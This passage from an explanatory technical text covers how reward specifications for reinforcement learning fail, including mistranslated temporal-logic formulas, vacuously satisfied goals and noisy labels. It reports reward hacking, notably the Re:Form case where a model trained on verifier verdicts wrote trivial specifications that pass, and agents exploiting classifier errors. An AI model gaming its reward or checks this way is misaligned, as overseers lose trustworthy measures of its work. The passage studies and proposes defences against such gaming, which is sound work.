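| RESTL | 68.4 | 59.9 |

Exact match rejects formulas that have the right meaning but a different form, so the share of translations with the right meaning is probably higher. The GPT-4 result is also out of date and is weak evidence of what current models can do.

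In 100 of RESTL's formulas, Fang and colleagues counted 6 errors in the basic statements, 15 in the operators and 18 in the numbers. Many such errors leave the formula well formed. For example, a simpler model was given the requirement that a signal "remains" below 0.3 for a period, but its formula used "eventually" instead of "always". The same mistake in translating "when a person appears, the robot remains stopped for three seconds" would require the robot to be stationary at only one moment in those three seconds.

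In another example, a car should brake if its rear radar detects an obstacle and it is in reverse gear. The translation left out the gear condition, so the car would also have to brake when it drives forward with an obstacle behind it. A syntax checker accepts both formulas.

RESTL itself learns from proxy rewards. Four learned reward models, each scaled from 0 to 1, score a formula's variables, its similarity to the original sentence when translated back into English, its length, and its similarity to the reference. Length has the largest weight, 0.35, although a formula can have the right length and the wrong meaning. Fang and colleagues report that the length reward mainly made the formulas easier to read.

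More capable models did well in a small test in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 English descriptions of four grid-world tasks and asked for reward machines, five times per task. o3 produced a correct machine every time. GPT-4o did so for three tasks but failed all five attempts at the most complex one, for which the researchers' own machine has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each failed machine had one wrong transition, which changed the reward. The researchers found these errors by comparing each machine with the description by hand. The descriptions were unusually precise and stated exactly when to give a reward and when to end the run.

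Designers can reduce the work of such comparisons by having two models translate the same sentence independently. For LTL formulas, a program can decide whether the two translations are equivalent and, if they aren't, produce a run on which they disagree for a person to judge. This method misses any misreading that both models share, for example because the English sentence was ambiguous.

### Doing nothing can satisfy a formula

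Even a correct translation can have an unwanted solution. Consider the requirement "whenever a parcel is loaded, it is eventually delivered":

$$G(\ell \rightarrow F\,d)$$

where ℓ means that the robot loads a parcel and d that it delivers one. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a robot that never loads anything satisfies this formula on every run. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

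Training can favor a policy that exploits this loophole. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 at a fixed final step if the run satisfies the formula. If the robot fails to deliver 5% of the parcels it loads, loading one parcel lowers its chance of the reward from 100% to 95%, so the optimal policy is to never load any.

A vacuity test replaces part of the formula with something harder to satisfy and checks whether the robot's runs still satisfy it. Replacing d (delivery) with "false" turns the formula into "the robot never loads a parcel". If every run satisfies this stronger formula, the delivery requirement had no effect. A simpler test counts how often the formula's condition, loading a parcel, was met. Zero violations in 1,000 runs is reassuring if the robot loaded parcels in 900 of them, but it is no evidence about delivery if the robot never loaded one.

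Designers can repair the formula by requiring the robot to load something, but a robot that loads one parcel and then stops would satisfy it. They could instead require that whenever a parcel is waiting at the dock, the robot eventually loads it. But a robot that parks in front of the conveyor belt, so that no parcel ever reaches the dock, satisfies this rule vacuously because its condition is never met. The test therefore has to cover every condition in the formula.

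### Specifications that pass because they promise little

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed a related failure in a model trained on a formal verifier's verdicts. The model received a program in the language Dafny and had to add a specification, which consists of preconditions stating what inputs the program accepts and postconditions stating what it guarantees about the output. Dafny's verifier, which is sound but incomplete, then tried to prove that the program meets the specification.

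When the reward depended only on whether a specification had valid syntax and passed the verifier, the share that passed rose considerably. But the quality of the specifications fell throughout training, because the model left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones. The proofs were valid and the specifications were true of the programs, but they described very little of what the programs did.

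Yan and colleagues responded with a subset reward, which compares the new specification with a reference. It requires two implications:

1. The reference precondition implies the new one, so the new specification covers at least the same inputs.
2. For those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition, so the new specification promises at least as much.

For example, take a program that returns the absolute value r of an integer x. The reference accepts every x and promises that r is at least 0 and equals x or −x. The code meets all of the following specifications:

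| Accepted inputs | Promise | Earns the subset reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Every x | r ≥ 0 | No, since it would allow r = 7 for x = 3 |
| x above 0 and below 0 | r = 7 | No, since it accepts no input at all |
| Every x | r ≥ 0 and r² = x² | Yes |

The second specification passes the verifier vacuously, but the first implication rules it out. In training, the subset reward slightly lowered the share of specifications that passed the verifier but greatly improved their quality. On 300 programs more complex than those in the training data, the largest model trained with reinforcement learning wrote specifications at least as strong as the reference in only 7.7% of cases, up from 4.7% before that training.

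The subset reward needs a reference specification for every program. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 beginner-level programs, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the references. If a reference leaves out an important property, a new specification can leave it out too and still earn the full reward. The trained model sometimes found true properties missing from the reference, but the reward did not require it to.

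A specification derived from a program's code describes what the program does, which may differ from what its user wanted. A formula derived from the robot's recorded behaviour would have the same problem. If the recordings include trips through the people zone, a formula that fits them all must permit such trips.

### Labels that miss people

Suppose a robot has the right formula, "never drive within one metre of a person", and a camera classifier supplies the labels. If the classifier misses a worker in dark clothing, the label is ∅, the reward machine stays in Working, and a shield that uses the same classifier lets the robot drive too close to the worker. Every proof about the formula still holds, but only for the labels the robot received.

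An average error rate can hide this danger. Suppose the classifier misses people in 2% of images and the robot takes five steps to pass a worker. If the errors were independent, the classifier would miss the worker on all five steps about three times in a billion. But if it always misses the same 2% of workers, this happens in 2% of encounters. Training can also raise the error rate, since a robot that gets more reward for short routes learns to prefer the aisles where the classifier misses people.

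False alarms cause a different problem because their effect persists in the reward machine's state. With a 1% chance of a false alarm per step, about 45% of 60-step runs with no real violation end in the Violated state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a single wrong label can affect all later estimates of the machine's state.

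Replacing hard labels with probabilities doesn't necessarily help. In one example, a mining robot must dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but cannot reliably distinguish gold from pyrite. It estimates a 60% chance of gold in a cell that contains only pyrite. If it digs there repeatedly and treats each estimate as independent evidence, its belief that it has found gold rises to 84% after two attempts and 99% after five. The belief should stay at 60%, because the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, however many times the robot digs there.

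*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an earlier study of a similar grid world, found that this happens in training, where agents exploited label errors by digging repeatedly in the same square. A fixed threshold on the label's probability worked only until an error crossed it. A method that accounted for the dependence between labels was much more robust. Li, Chen and colleagues likewise propose a network that estimates the machine's state from the whole history, which can learn that a second look at the same cell adds no information.

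Noise also matters when a program learns the reward machine itself. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) starts from the probability that an event occurred, given the sensor reading. Suppose 1% of images contain a person, and a detector flags 95% of those images and 5% of the rest. Then only about 16% of the flagged images contain a person.

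Prob-IRM learns a reward machine from recorded runs, with a penalty for each run the machine doesn't fit. It minimises the sum of these penalties and the machine's complexity. If fitting an odd run would add 5 to the complexity and the penalty for ignoring it is 3, Prob-IRM ignores it. In environments with several levels of noise, agents using Prob-IRM did about as well as agents with hand-written machines, and better than agents that used a recurrent neural network to remember the past.

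### Learning the labels and auditing them

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* tests how well an agent performs when all its labels come from a learned classifier. Li, Klassen and colleagues trained the classifier on recorded runs with correct labels, then used its output to run reward machines for new tasks. The agent never saw the true reward during training. In a grid world with coloured shapes, it achieved at least 94% of the best known return on all four tasks. A simulated robot arm that had to uncover a green box and lift it succeeded 61% of the time.

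The baseline for comparison was a network trained to predict each task's reward directly from the history of observations, without separate labels or a reward machine. On the robot arm, the policy trained on this network had a high predicted return but a true return close to zero. This is a clear case of reward hacking, which the learned labels avoided on the same recorded data.

The comparison favours splitting a learned reward into labels and a fixed machine, but the training labels came from a hand-written program with access to the simulator, so they contained no human errors. The tasks also used only 5 and 11 propositions. Li, Klassen and colleagues warn that wrong labels can still lead to harmful behaviour, and that an attacker could craft inputs that change the labels.

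People can also audit separate labels one at a time. For the warehouse robot, the images should come from runs of the trained policy, because training changes what the camera sees. Reviewers should focus on images in which the detector found nobody. If they find no person in 300 such images from separate runs, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such images contain one, by the same bound as for formulas learned from traces.

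That may not be enough. With the detector described above, only about 0.05% of the images without an alarm contain a person, so a random sample would need thousands of images to include even a few misses. Staged tests are more efficient. Engineers can place dummies in the robot's path in different clothing, postures and lighting, and measure how often the detector misses them.

### Pass/fail scores and independent evaluation

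A pass/fail score is bounded by construction, but a model can still over-optimize it, as with other bounded rewards. This happened in *Re:Form*. Suppose a model writes a trivial specification 10% of the time, which always passes, and a detailed one the rest of the time, which passes 60% of the time. Its average score is 0.64. If it writes only trivial specifications, the score rises to 1. This change requires a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the original model, so a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 would subtract only about 0.02 from the gain of 0.36.

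Software can pass its tests and still be wrong, just as it can pass verification against a weak specification and still be wrong. Adding tests helps only if they cover behaviour that the existing tests missed.

The most general check is an independent evaluation that training doesn't use. In the *Re:Form* experiment, the comparison with reference specifications was not part of the reward at first, so it showed quality falling while the verifier's pass rate rose. Once Yan and colleagues added the comparison to the reward, it was no longer independent. Their later results come from programs the model had not seen, but rely largely on the measure that training had optimised.

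Public benchmarks can also stop being independent tests if models have trained on their material. GPT-4o did about as well as the largest fine-tuned model on DafnyBench, an existing benchmark, but on the new programs it almost never wrote a specification that passed the verifier. Yan and colleagues think GPT-4o may have seen some of DafnyBench's material in training.

For the warehouse robot, designers could train on labels from the onboard camera and evaluate with pressure mats in the floor, which are unlikely to fail where the camera does. People could also watch a sample of runs and judge whether each delivery was acceptable. The sample should include the runs with the highest training scores as well as random ones, because a robot that exploits the reward is likely to score highly. If the designers compare 20 trained policies and keep the one the reviewers like best, they also select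 for the reviewers' mistakes, so they need to test the chosen policy on new runs with new reviewers.
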